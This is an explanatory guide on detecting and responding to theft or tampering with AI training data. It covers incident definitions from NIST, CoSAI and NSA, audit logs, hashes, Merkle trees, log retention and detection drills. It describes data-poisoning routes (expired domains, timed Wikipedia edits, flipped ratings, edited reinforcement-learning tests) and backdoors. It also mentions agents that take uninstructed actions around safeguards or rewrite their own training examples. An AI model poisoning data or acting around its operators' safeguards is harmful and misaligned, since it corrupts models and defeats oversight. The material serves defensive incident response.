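# Responding to unauthorised access to, or alteration of, AI training data

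## What counts as a training data incident and why it needs its own procedure

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from its training data. The model is a very large file of numbers called parameters, which are close to random when training starts. A program feeds in a batch of data, measures how far the model's output is from the data, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can draft a letter or debug a program. Anyone who can change the training data can therefore change the model's behaviour without access to the model itself.

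Developers train large language models on several kinds of data. Initial training uses text in bulk, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that follows, uses a far smaller set of example requests with good answers. Preference ratings record which of two answers a person liked better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This requires tasks and a way to score them, such as a programming problem with tests that the solution has to pass. Someone could do damage by editing one test without changing the problem, because training would then reward the wrong solutions.

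Most of this material typically sits in cloud storage, in containers called buckets that any program with the right key can open. Outside companies that offer fine-tuning as a service hold some of it. Most open datasets are on Hugging Face, a public hosting site. For *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched all the public datasets there, 187 million files, for passwords and access keys. The scan found 221,303 that still worked, across 6,003 datasets. Some opened cloud storage and hosted databases, so a stolen dataset can also give an intruder access to other systems. Ayrey's company sells tools for finding such secrets and so has an incentive to report a high count, but whether a key works is easy to check.

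Staff engineers, contractors who write examples or rate answers, and suppliers who sell finished datasets all add to or change training data. Automated pipelines (chains of scripts that download, filter and reformat files) probably make more changes than all these people together. AI agents, which are models with tools and a task to carry out, can write those scripts, generate examples and score answers. Customers also contribute without meaning to. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that what users type may end up in future training data and that developers need to be able to track it.

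Nearly all of these people and programs have valid credentials, so whether they had permission to do what they did is a better test for an incident than whether someone broke in.

### Four events that need separate names

Exposure means that outsiders could have reached the data, with no evidence yet that anyone did. Suppose an engineer at a company that makes a medical chatbot opens a storage bucket of fine-tuning conversations to the public so that a contractor can fetch one file, then forgets to close it for nine days. This puts patients' privacy at risk. If the setting also let strangers write to the bucket, someone could have altered the data, which could change how the next model behaves.

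A real case shows how easily the word "leak" runs ahead of the facts. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that the research outlet Cybernews had found an open bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, among them more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. The article called this a breach, yet nobody had confirmed any malicious access. (These were chat logs, and nothing in the report shows that 302.ai trained a model on them.)

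Unauthorised access means that someone has actually read or copied the data. For example, a former contractor whose account nobody closed might log in and download 40,000 preference ratings to sell to a competitor. No record changes and no model behaves differently, but the developer loses the secrecy of personal details, trade secrets and perhaps the answers to tests it meant to use on future models. Unauthorised access affected customers of the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in October 2026. Intruders came in through a cloud provider and reached datasets, invoices and payment history, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

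Unauthorised alteration covers adding, changing, relabelling and deleting data. Insiders can do it too, even without ill will. For example, a contractor paid per rating might save time by running a script that marks the longer answer as the better one in every pair. The contractor's login is valid and the work arrives on schedule, but the next model trained on those ratings learns to give long-winded answers. When someone deliberately alters data to make a model behave the way they want, it is called poisoning. An especially awkward form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input.

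The last event happens outside the developer's systems, when a source changes before the developer downloads it. Many datasets are lists of web addresses. Suppose one address belongs to a gardening site whose owner lets the registration lapse. A stranger buys the domain and fills the old pages with false claims about the safety of a weedkiller, and the developer's download script collects them a month later. The threat to the model is the same as if someone had altered the data inside the company, but there is much less evidence, because the developer's logs show an ordinary download by an authorised script. Only a comparison with an earlier fingerprint of the page would reveal the change.

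One incident can pass through several of these stages. A bucket that was only exposed on Monday may have been accessed by Wednesday, and the intruder may have added something to it, so the first label should stay provisional.

### The ordinary response cycle

Security teams already have a standard procedure for responding to incidents. In the United States, the main guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-61, revision 3. It organises the work into six functions. Three cover preparation: govern (set policy and decide who has authority), identify (know what the organisation owns and what threatens it) and protect (put safeguards in place). The other three cover the response itself: detect (find and analyse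 possible attacks), respond (which includes containing the incident and removing its cause) and recover (return to normal operation). Lessons feed back into all six at any point. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases and dated from a time when most incidents were over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### Why restoring the data does not restore the model

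The problem arises during recovery. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery normally involves restoring systems from clean backups, replacing compromised files with clean versions, installing patches and changing passwords. This works for a database. If an intruder changes a price from £50 to £5 on Monday and the shop restores the correct table on Tuesday, customers pay £50 on Wednesday, because the till looks up the price for every sale.

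Restoring an altered dataset doesn't repair a model already trained on it, because the model doesn't look anything up in that data. During training, each altered example slightly changes a great many parameters, and later examples change them further. The parameters contain no separate record of each example that the developer could delete, and no link from a value back to the examples that changed it. Models since fine-tuned from the affected one may have inherited the change, and customers may be running copies. A responder also can't dismiss the incident because the altered share was tiny, since a small number of documents can be enough to poison a model.

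For AI models, the Coalition for Secure AI takes recovery to mean recreating or retraining the model from a trusted baseline and testing the result before release. This may take an afternoon for a small fine-tuned model, but it can mean repeating months of computation for a large one. A checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved partway through training, can serve as the clean backup, but only if someone can show that it was saved before training reached the altered data.

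The NIST cycle still seems to apply to training data incidents. A model is one more damaged asset, an old checkpoint is one more backup, and the guide already tells responders to check backups for signs of compromise before using them. A post on Microsoft's security blog likewise holds that most of the fundamentals carry over, including the need to put someone in command and to stop ongoing harm before the investigation is complete. The six functions give a responder the right headings, but most of the difficulty lies in steps they don't supply, which are working out which models read a given file and deciding whether a model that read it is still fit to use.

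Repairs are also harder to check than in ordinary software, where a tester can repeat the input that used to fail and see that it now works. Microsoft points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and that its behaviour can have several causes at once, including training data, so a fix needs long monitoring under varied conditions. Checking is harder still when there is a backdoor, because even a thousand clean test results are little evidence that it is gone if none of the tests contained the trigger.

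After someone steals training data, changing passwords stops further copying but does nothing about the copy already taken. The developer can cancel any access keys that were in the data, warn the people the data describes and stop relying on test questions that were in it. But the developer can't get the dataset back, and a thief's promise to delete it is worth little because nobody can check.

### How official bodies define an AI security incident

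US federal law, whose definition the NIST guide adopts, defines an incident as anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. A violation of law or of security policy also counts. Theft and tampering plainly qualify, the contractor's shortcut probably does as a breach of policy, and an open bucket arguably does even before anyone finds it. The lapsed gardening site is harder to classify because its new owner has every right to edit the pages. It's unclear that anything has happened "without lawful authority", even once the false text is in the developer's storage.

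NIST has been trying to work out what to add for AI. At a workshop it held in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories: AI cybersecurity incidents, in which someone attacks an AI system, and AI-induced incidents, in which an AI system's misuse or malfunction causes harm. The paper took its working definition of the first category from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between the US government and industry. The definition covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that the AI enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them.

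Their examples include data poisoning and the compromise of datasets in the supply chain, so training data is clearly meant to be covered. The wording fits it less well, because a dataset may sit in a storage bucket for months before any model exists, and that bucket is hard to describe as part of an AI system.

The agencies have since distinguished more sharply between AI as the target of an incident and AI as its source. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around the operator's rules or safeguards. (The document uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier ones used "AI".) A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which can be any information or information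 system. The same incident can be both. If an agent rewrote its own training examples without being told to, the agent would be the source and the data would be the target. A model acting on a backdoor that an attacker planted is not a control incident, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) gives a definition from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. Under that definition, an AI incident is an event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it. In a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents, 95% involved no attacker. That is a good reason not to assume malice, but the analysis predates today's language models, and visible failures are more likely to reach the press than quiet intrusions.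 The definition also has a gap, because it excludes cases where a thief copies a training set and no model misbehaves.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) comes closest to a classification for data, with three kinds of incident. Poisoning is deliberate contamination of training data to induce particular behaviour, such as fake reviews that make a model favour certain products. Leakage is unauthorised access to, or removal of, sensitive data, as when hackers reach medical records used for training. A "data integrity violation" is tampering with the inputs of a working system, such as the sensor readings of a self-driving car. This last name is misleading, because security staff use "integrity" to mean that nobody has improperly changed the data, and so would naturally file an altered training set there. In CoSAI's scheme, altered training data belongs under poisoning, and only if the alteration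 was deliberate. The contractor's script has no obvious place in the scheme, and neither does an open bucket that nobody is known to have accessed. It is safer to classify an incident first by what happened to the data, because the motive often takes longest to establish.

These definitions are still changing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November that updating SP 800-61 is among the areas for future work. The agency is also taking comments until 18 December on a new draft of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026). Not many companies have updated their response plans for AI incidents, according to *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), a lawyer's opinion piece.

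### The questions a response has to answer

Whichever definition applies, the responder faces the same questions, and each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What happened: exposure, access, alteration, or a change at an outside source? When did it begin and end?
2. Which data did it touch, down to the file or record if possible?
3. Which training runs read that data, and which models came out of them?
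4. What must the developer repair, in the data and in the models, and what is beyond repair?
5. Whom must the developer tell, and by when?

The last question logically follows the others, but it may need an answer sooner. Some legal deadlines expire long before anyone can finish tracing the models, so the first notice may have to go out while the answer to the second question is still a guess.

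## The records that must exist before an incident

A responder can close a storage bucket or halt a training run within minutes, but can't turn on logging retroactively. Most of the evidence about an incident therefore has to come from records the developer was already keeping when it began. If a record is missing, the responder has to assume that anything it might have ruled out did happen. That can mean warning everyone whose data is in a dataset that wasn't stolen, or retraining a model that wasn't affected.

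### Five records and what each one answers

Suppose a company that makes a customer-service model stores 12 million preference ratings in 3,000 files. Early on 3 March, someone logs in with a contractor's account, downloads one file, flips 1,900 of its ratings so that they favour the worse answer, and uploads the result. The next day, a script saves the ratings as a snapshot, a named version that nobody edits afterwards, and a training run uses it. A responder would need an entry from each of five records to reconstruct these events. The values below are invented.

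| Record | Question it answers | Fields in a sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Read log | Who read or copied which file, and when? | Time: 3 March, 02:14:07. Account: rater-217. Action: download. File: ratings-0412, version 6. Size: 48 MB. Network address: 203.0.113.9. Job or ticket: none. Outcome: allowed. |
| Change log | Who changed which data, and who approved it? | Time: 3 March, 02:31:50. Account: rater-217. File: ratings-0412. Hash before: 9f3a… Hash after: 61c8… Records changed: 1,900. Reason given: "label fixes". Approver: none. Signature of the account holder. Hash of the previous entry: d07e… |
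| Snapshot manifest | What exactly did this version contain? | Snapshot: prefs-03-04. Number of files: 3,000. For each file, its name, size, hash, source and date obtained (ratings-0412, 48 MB, 61c8…, contractor upload, 3 March). Hash of the whole snapshot. Signature. |
| Lineage | Which runs and models used this version? | Snapshot: prefs-03-04, with its hash. Training run: run-88. Starting model: support-5. Code version: 7b1e. Final checkpoint: 88-final. Released as: support-5.1, on 2 June. |
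| Data-order record | Which data did the run read at which step? | Run: run-88. Step: 41,200. Records read: 256 record numbers, among them number 3,077 of ratings-0412. Last checkpoint before this step: 41,000. |

Without the read log, nobody can tell exposure from unauthorised access, so the company has to treat everything the account could reach as copied. The Coalition for Secure AI lists the time, the identity of the person or machine, and a session number among the essential fields of any log. The session number lets an investigator match entries from different systems. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, a program can also attach up to four notes of its own to each request, such as a job name or a justification. If every training job attaches its run number, the read log becomes a second, separately kept record of which runs opened which files. But whoever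 makes the request writes the notes, so an intruder can put anything in them.

Each entry in the change log needs the file's hash (a kind of fingerprint, explained below) from before and after the change, which ties the entry to two exact versions. Without the log, comparing two snapshots will still show that ratings-0412 changed between them, but not which account changed it, at what hour, or that nobody approved it. A script that reformats a million files at once needs only one entry, with a hash of the whole set before and after.

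A manifest is a signed list of the files in a snapshot, with the hash of each. A responder can use it to recognise a clean backup, since a backup may have been made after the intrusion. With one hash per file, the company can tell that ratings-0412 has changed, but to find out which of its 4,000 ratings are different, it needs either the old copy or a separate hash for each rating.

Lineage records link the snapshot to the training runs that used it and to the resulting checkpoints and released models, including models later fine-tuned from an affected one. Without these records, any model trained since 3 March could be affected.

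The data-order record is the one developers are most likely to think they don't need. Training programs usually shuffle the data, so an altered file might come up at any point in the run, and the record lets a responder work out which checkpoints were saved before it did. A compact version stores only the random seed, the number from which the program generates its shuffle. Anyone with the same seed, code and snapshot can then regenerate the order, unless the run crashed and restarted with a different batch size or number of machines. Logging the record numbers actually used is safer, and 12 million of them take up 96 megabytes at eight bytes each. Reinforcement learning needs a fuller record because the model produces its own attempts during training. Each entry has to include the task, the attempt, the score and the version of the test used for scoring, since somebody could edit the test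 during the run.

### How hashes and signatures expose tampering

A log is only as good as the difficulty of rewriting it, and three techniques supply most of that difficulty.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes, which people write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a company hashed ratings-0412 in February and gets the same hash in July, the file hasn't changed.

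An intruder who can edit the file may also be able to edit the stored hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including in each log entry the hash of the entry before it. If an intruder rewrites the fourth of ten entries, its hash no longer matches the value stored in the fifth. Correcting the fifth changes its hash too, so the intruder has to rewrite every entry up to the tenth. Somebody with full control of the log could do that in a second, but the new tenth hash wouldn't match a copy of the original held somewhere they can't reach, such as an outside auditor's files. An intruder could more simply delete the last few entries, which leaves a shorter chain with no broken links, but the copy would expose that too.

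A digital signature shows which key was used to approve a revision. The signer has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may have. Software signs a revision by hashing it and combining the hash with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches that exact revision, but can't use it to make a new signature. If every revision in the change log is signed, an intruder who rewrites an old entry also has to steal the private key of the person who signed it. A signature identifies a person only indirectly, because it still passes the check if five contractors share the key or a thief copies it.

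Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines these techniques to protect its own logs. Its logging service, CloudTrail, can deliver digest files that refer to the log files it has written. Each digest contains the hash of the previous one, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes how CloudTrail signs each digest. The service combines set fields of the digest into a string, hashes the string with SHA-256 and signs the hash with a private key that it uses only in that AWS region. Customers can then check whether anyone modified or deleted a log file after delivery, according to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*. AWS notes elsewhere that its standard checking tool covers only log files that a digest refers to. The check also cannot recover an event that CloudTrail never logged.

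### Proving that one file was in a snapshot

Suppose a supplier discovers that one of its files was malicious and asks a developer whether a certain snapshot contained it. The developer could send the full manifest, but for a snapshot of 1,048,576 files the hashes alone take up about 33.5 megabytes, and the file names may be confidential. A Merkle tree lets the developer answer with much less data.

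To build the tree, a program hashes each of the 1,048,576 (2^20) files, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288. It repeats the pairing and hashing, halving the number each time, until a single hash remains after 20 rounds. This hash, called the root, depends on every byte of every file, and the developer signs it.

To prove that a file is in the snapshot, the developer sends the file's position and the 20 hashes that it meets on the way up, one from each round. The supplier already has the file and does the rest:

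1. Hash the file.
2. Join the result with the first of the 20 hashes, on the left or right as the position dictates, and hash the pair.
3. Repeat with the second hash, the third, and so on to the twentieth.
4. Compare the outcome with the signed root.

If they match, the file was in the snapshot. Twenty 32-byte hashes take up 640 bytes, and doubling the number of files would add only one more hash.

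The same tree speeds up the search for an altered file. A program starts at the roots of two snapshots with the same layout, compares each half of one with the matching half of the other, goes into whichever half differs, and repeats. It needs about 40 comparisons to find one altered file among the million.

Proving that a file was absent takes a little more work. If the developer sorts the tree by hash, it can show that the two hashes on either side of where the file's hash would fall are adjacent. This only rules out an exact copy. If a script removed one blank line from the malicious file before training, the file's hash would change, and the proof would still hold even though the model had trained on the malicious content.

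### A valid signature on bad data

All of these techniques establish that data hasn't changed since somebody hashed or signed it, but they can't show that the data was good to begin with. A contractor who runs a script to mark the longer answer as better will sign the ratings with a genuine key, and every later check will pass.

Hashing a dataset on arrival does not detect changes made before then. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a copy is taken, leaving editors too little time to revert it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, reports an analysis suggesting that this could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia.

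Hashing works better when it starts at the source. For datasets that are lists of web addresses, the same guidance estimates that an attacker could buy enough expired domains, like that of the gardening site, to poison the data effectively for about $1,000 in many cases, and for as little as $60 with the dataset COYO-700M. NSA (2025) recommends that whoever compiles such a list attach a hash to each item and that anyone downloading it discard items that don't match. The check takes almost no resources to run, but it also discards some good pages, because websites change for innocent reasons too.

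### What the NSA and its partners ask for

The NSA published its guidance in May 2025 with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The main record it requires is a signed database of where data came from, with a ledger of changes that people can add to but not edit. The stated aim is that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". The developer should sign the original data, and anyone who later revises it should sign the revision. This applies to the initial data and to any later training that affects the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and human feedback.

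NSA also wants lasting transformations treated as changes. If a script crops an image and saves the result, the cropped image should be added as a new entry with a note of what was done to it. Before each training run, software should check the database's certificate, the credential that authenticates its signing key. If the check fails, NSA says to abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications. This is easy for a small fine-tuning job, but on a large run with thousands of processors waiting, somebody will be tempted to override the check. The developer should therefore decide beforehand who may override it, and log any override.

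Whatever hash function a company uses, it can satisfy the "no single entity" condition only by dividing up the work so that the person who can change the ratings can't also approve the change, hold the log's signing key and control the only copy of the latest hash. In a company of six people, that may be impossible without outside help. Sending the latest hash to an accountant or a customer every evening is an easy substitute, and the company has little reason not to do it, since the hash reveals nothing useful about the data.

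An append-only ledger also conflicts with deletion. According to the guidance, developers may need to remove older material, and privacy law can require them to erase a person's details. The usual compromise is to delete the record but keep its hash in the ledger, which shows that the record existed and when it was deleted. However, a short record such as a phone number can be recovered from its hash, because there are few enough possible numbers that anyone could hash them all and look for a match. The developer should therefore add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and destroy that value when deleting the record.

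None of the ten general practices in the guidance includes logging individual reads or recording the order in which a training run used its data. This may be because the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, and secondarily for large developers. A developer that followed the ten practices exactly would have good evidence about alteration but much weaker evidence about theft.

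### The UK code and the European standard

Two documents turn some of this into formal requirements. In January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* and submitted it to the European standards body ETSI as the basis for an international standard. The resulting standard is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, and ETSI adopted its current version, 2.1.1, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

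The two documents set out almost identically worded requirements for records. Developers must create an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts, partly to support incident response. Developers who use public data must also document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. Both documents recommend, but do not require, recording at least the source (such as the web address) and the date and time of collection, so that the developer can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected its data. The organisation that runs an AI system must log system and user actions for use in investigations.

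| | UK code | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 31 January 2025 | V2.1.1, December 2025 |
| Status | Voluntary government code | European standard, adopted nationally by September 2026 |
| Audit trail covering datasets | Required (2.3) | Required (5.1.2-3) |
| Source address and time of collection | Recommended (8.2.1) | Recommended (5.2.4-2.1) |
| Hashes of model components shared with others | Required (8.1.2) | Required (5.2.4-1.2) |
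| Log of system and user actions | Required of operators (12.1) | Required of operators (5.4.2-1) |

The code and the ETSI standard differ mostly in status, so it hardly matters which one a developer follows when deciding what to log. The government promised to bring the code into line with the standard, and in January 2026 the trade body techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that this would happen soon. In May, however, the code's official page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no update since publication.

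The gaps in both texts matter more. The explicit requirement for hashes covers model components that a developer releases to others, but not training data. Both texts require tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" assets, which arguably implies a manifest, but a developer could read it more loosely. Neither sets a minimum period for keeping logs or requires tamper-resistant logs. For the lapsed gardening site, the web address and collection time are useful because the developer can compare the time with the date the domain changed owners. But without a hash or a stored copy, nobody can establish what the page contained when the script fetched it.

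The UK government commissioned a companion document with more practical advice, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. It recommends automatic logging of training operations and dataset changes. For critical systems with compliance requirements, it recommends write-once storage, which lets people read a log but not alter it. It also advises companies that fine-tune through an outside provider to log the datasets they use for training and testing. This is sensible, since a small customer can't count on the provider to have kept them. These are examples, and developers may meet the code in other ways.

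### How audit trails fail

The most common failure is probably that nobody turned on logging for the data files. By default, CloudTrail records administrative actions, such as creating a bucket. Reads and writes of the individual files inside it are called data events, and CloudTrail records these only if the customer selects them and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. An AWS support article explains that they are also missing from the service's built-in event history. AWS's security guidance page *WKLD.07* advises customers to turn on this logging for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data.

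Google Cloud divides its logs in the same way. Its log of administrative activity is always on, while its Data Access logs are off until a customer enables them. Despite their name, the Data Access logs cover creating, deleting and moving files as well as reading them. Azure Blob Storage generates logs but doesn't store them until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting", according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. Customers have to select reads, writes and deletions separately for each storage resource. One customer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site was collecting reads and writes correctly but had never received an entry for a deletion.

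With default settings on any of the three, these logs would therefore record neither the download nor the replacement of ratings-0412.

Google's audit logs have gaps even when they are switched on. They don't track access to public files, though responders most want to know who accessed a bucket when it was made public by mistake. Google suggests a separate product, usage logs, for tracking this access, but the company must have enabled them beforehand. The audit logs also omit deletions by Google's automatic clean-up rules. And if a logged-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's management console, the entry leaves out the user's email address and network address, so the company can't tell from it who downloaded the file.

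Even a perfect log can't identify who made a change if people share credentials. If fifteen raters use one login, the log will show that "labelling-team" changed 1,900 ratings, but not which rater changed them. Engineers also often borrow a pipeline's account to fix something quickly, and their manual edits then look like routine processing. Each person needs a separate account, and each automated job needs its own short-lived credentials and a log field naming whoever started it. The same applies to AI agents, which may otherwise make thousands of edits under an engineer's account while the engineer is away.

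Logs also need protection from anyone with an administrator's power to edit them, whether a dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. Hash chains and signatures reveal that a log file is missing but can't restore it, while write-once storage prevents its deletion. Google Cloud customers can create their own log store and lock it, which Google Cloud describes as protection against deleting logs before their retention period ends. The store is best kept in a separate account run by different people. An administrator may still be able to stop future logging, so any change to the logging settings should send an alert to someone outside the team that made the change.

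Deleting logs too soon is the easiest failure to overlook, because logging seems to work until somebody needs an old entry. By default, Google keeps Data Access logs for 30 days and administrative logs for 400. In the example, the entry for the download on 3 March would be deleted on 2 April, two months before the model came out on 2 June. If a customer noticed in July that the model gave oddly poor answers, the most useful evidence would have been gone for three months.

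Security teams ordinarily decide how long to keep records by estimating how long an intruder might go unnoticed. Records about training data need to be kept longer, because altered data can sit unused for months and then affect a model that stays in service for years. Both the UK code and the ETSI standard acknowledge that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. A reasonable rule would be to keep the change log, manifests, lineage and data-order records for as long as any model that depends on them is in use, and for about a year afterwards. The read log is bulkier and more intrusive, so it should be handled separately.

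### How much to log

Training runs read far more training data than anything else does. One pass over a snapshot of 1,048,576 files produces at least that many read events, and more if the program fetches each file in pieces. If each log entry takes about a kilobyte, which is a reasonable guess, one pass produces about a gigabyte of logs. When several teams run experiments every day, these logs can become expensive, and they make the one suspicious download at 02:14 hard to find among millions of legitimate reads.

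The cheapest remedy is to pack many small records into larger files. This reduces the number of events, but an entry then shows only that somebody opened a file of 10,000 records. AWS also lets customers log only chosen operations, files or accounts, and it can aggregate events. Excluding the training job's own account would be a mistake, even though it generates nearly all the traffic, because the log would then miss an intruder who had stolen the job's credentials, which can usually read everything. Aggregated entries, such as one per job per hour with a count of files read, keep most of the saving and would still show a training account reading data when no training was running.

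How much to log also depends on the data. Preference ratings, fine-tuning examples and the tests used in reinforcement learning are expensive to make and influential, and they are small enough for a developer to log every read and write. Theft is less of a worry for bulk text from the public web, because the thief could have downloaded most of it anyway, but altering that text is as dangerous as altering any other data. For bulk text, it makes sense to log every write and only summarise the reads.

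Detailed logs can conflict with staff privacy. A full log of what each rater opened and changed also shows when they started work, how fast they worked and when they took breaks. Managers may want to use it to monitor raters, and raters who know this may object or share logins, which would prevent investigators from tracing changes to individuals. The objection is fair, but if the log omitted names altogether, the company could not distinguish one careless contractor from a stolen account.

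A workable compromise is to identify each person in the long-lived logs by a code. Someone outside the data team keeps the list that links codes to names and opens it only for a named incident. Google has separate permissions for reading Data Access logs and administrative logs, so a company can let only investigators read the Data Access logs. Network addresses and reading times can expire earlier, perhaps after a year. The company may then never identify an intruder who only copied data and went unnoticed for two years, and it should accept that risk knowingly when it chooses how long to keep these records.

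### Proving to an outsider which data went into a model

Every entry in the lineage record is the developer's own statement. A signature shows that the developer claimed run-88 used the snapshot prefs-03-04, but a customer or regulator cannot tell from the signature whether the claim is true. A developer that wanted to hide an incident could sign an unaltered snapshot and train on an altered one.

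*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of what a model was trained on. The developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, its order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results with the transcript. The method also uses the fact that a model fits data unusually well for a short while after training on it. If the transcript lists certain documents just before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should do better on them than on similar documents it hasn't seen.

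This early work is a good reason to keep the data-order record and frequent checkpoints, since such checks need both. However, they offer limited protection against poisoning. If a verifier has enough compute to repeat only 5% of the stretches of training, chosen at random, and the altered data sits in just one of them, the check has a 95% chance of missing it. Different hardware can also produce slightly different parameters from the same data, so the comparison has to allow some disagreement, and a small alteration might fall within that margin.

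The NSA's 2025 recommendations rely more on promises. The agency wants developers of large general-purpose models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and it advises buyers to consider demanding such certificates from anyone who supplies a dataset or model. It also recommends content credentials, which are signed labels attached to an image or other file that list its origin and edits. A buyer can cite a certificate in a dispute. But because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier can sign it honestly after checking very little, so a buyer should ask which of the five records the supplier consulted before signing.

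### Testing the records with a drill

A company can go for years without noticing that any of the five records are missing, and find out only during an incident. The ETSI standard requires developers to test their incident plans as well as write them, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends simulations and regular practice at restoring systems. Tabletop exercises are useful for settling who calls whom, but they don't reveal that a log has been switched off, because the participants assume it is on.

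A better test is to plant a harmless change that nobody approved and see what happens:

1. A manager outside the data team authorises the drill and writes down the exact change, the account and the time. Someone independent receives a hash of this note in advance, so that nobody can adjust the story later.
2. An engineer makes the change by a route that an intruder might use, for example by correcting one spelling mistake or duplicating one record through a contractor's account.
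3. The clock runs until somebody reports the change. If nobody has done so after a set period, such as 30 days, the drill counts as a miss.
4. The responders use only the records to name the file, the account, and every training run and model that read the altered data. The manager compares their list with one from another source, such as the job history of the training machines.
5. The engineer restores the data and adds the drill to the change log, so that it doesn't become a mystery for somebody else.

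This drill measures the time to detection and the share of affected runs that responders can find from the records. The second is often more instructive. Suppose the responders find four runs and the job history shows five. The fifth might belong to a researcher who copied the snapshot into a personal folder and trained from there, which broke the recorded link to the original. The company can then search for other copies by hash and forbid training from unregistered folders. To test the read log, the company can run a similar drill in which an unapproved account downloads a file instead of changing one.

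If the company catches *n* such changes in a row, it could still be missing up to about 3/*n* of all such changes, at 95% confidence. If it misses a fraction *p*, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest plausible *p* makes this chance 5%, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A company that runs a drill every month for a year and catches the planted change every time can rule out a miss rate above about 22%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 clean drills, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300. Software could plant a small change every week and reach 60 drills in just over a year. But this calculation assumes that the drills resemble real attacks, and catching 60 spelling corrections in the same folder is poor evidence that anyone would notice 1,900 flipped ratings uploaded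 under a valid login.

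## Recognising an incident and acting in the first hours

In a real incident, unlike in a drill, nobody has documented in advance what will be changed. The first sign is usually something small with several innocent explanations, and someone has to decide quickly whether to treat it as an attack.

| Signal | Possible innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A file's hash doesn't match the manifest | A failed download, or a script that changed the line endings | A second copy of the file, and its entries in the change log |
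| A revision has no valid signature | An expired key, or a new pipeline that nobody set up to sign its work | Which account uploaded it, and whether its holder remembers doing so |
| An account edits labels it doesn't usually touch | Someone covering for a colleague on leave | The ticket for the work, and a phone call to the account holder |
| An account reads far more files than usual | A new training job or a backup | The job history for the same hours |
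| A supplier warns that one of its files was malicious | The file never reached this developer | The manifests, searched by the file's hash, then a search for near copies |
| An outside researcher reports an open bucket or a copy of the data for sale | The copy comes from an older leak or from public pages | The bucket's settings, and a sample of the copy compared with past snapshots |
| A model behaves oddly | A software bug, or a change to its instructions | Whether the previous version does the same with the same input |

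The first four signals can reach a responder within minutes if software watches the logs. Odd behaviour may take months to appear.

The edit of 3 March in the earlier example would have passed most of these checks. Rater-217 was an account for editing ratings, its signature was genuine, and the hash matched because a script built the manifest a day after the change. Only the hour, the number of ratings flipped in one upload, and the empty approver field were out of place. An alert for an empty approver field is easy to write and needs no statistics.

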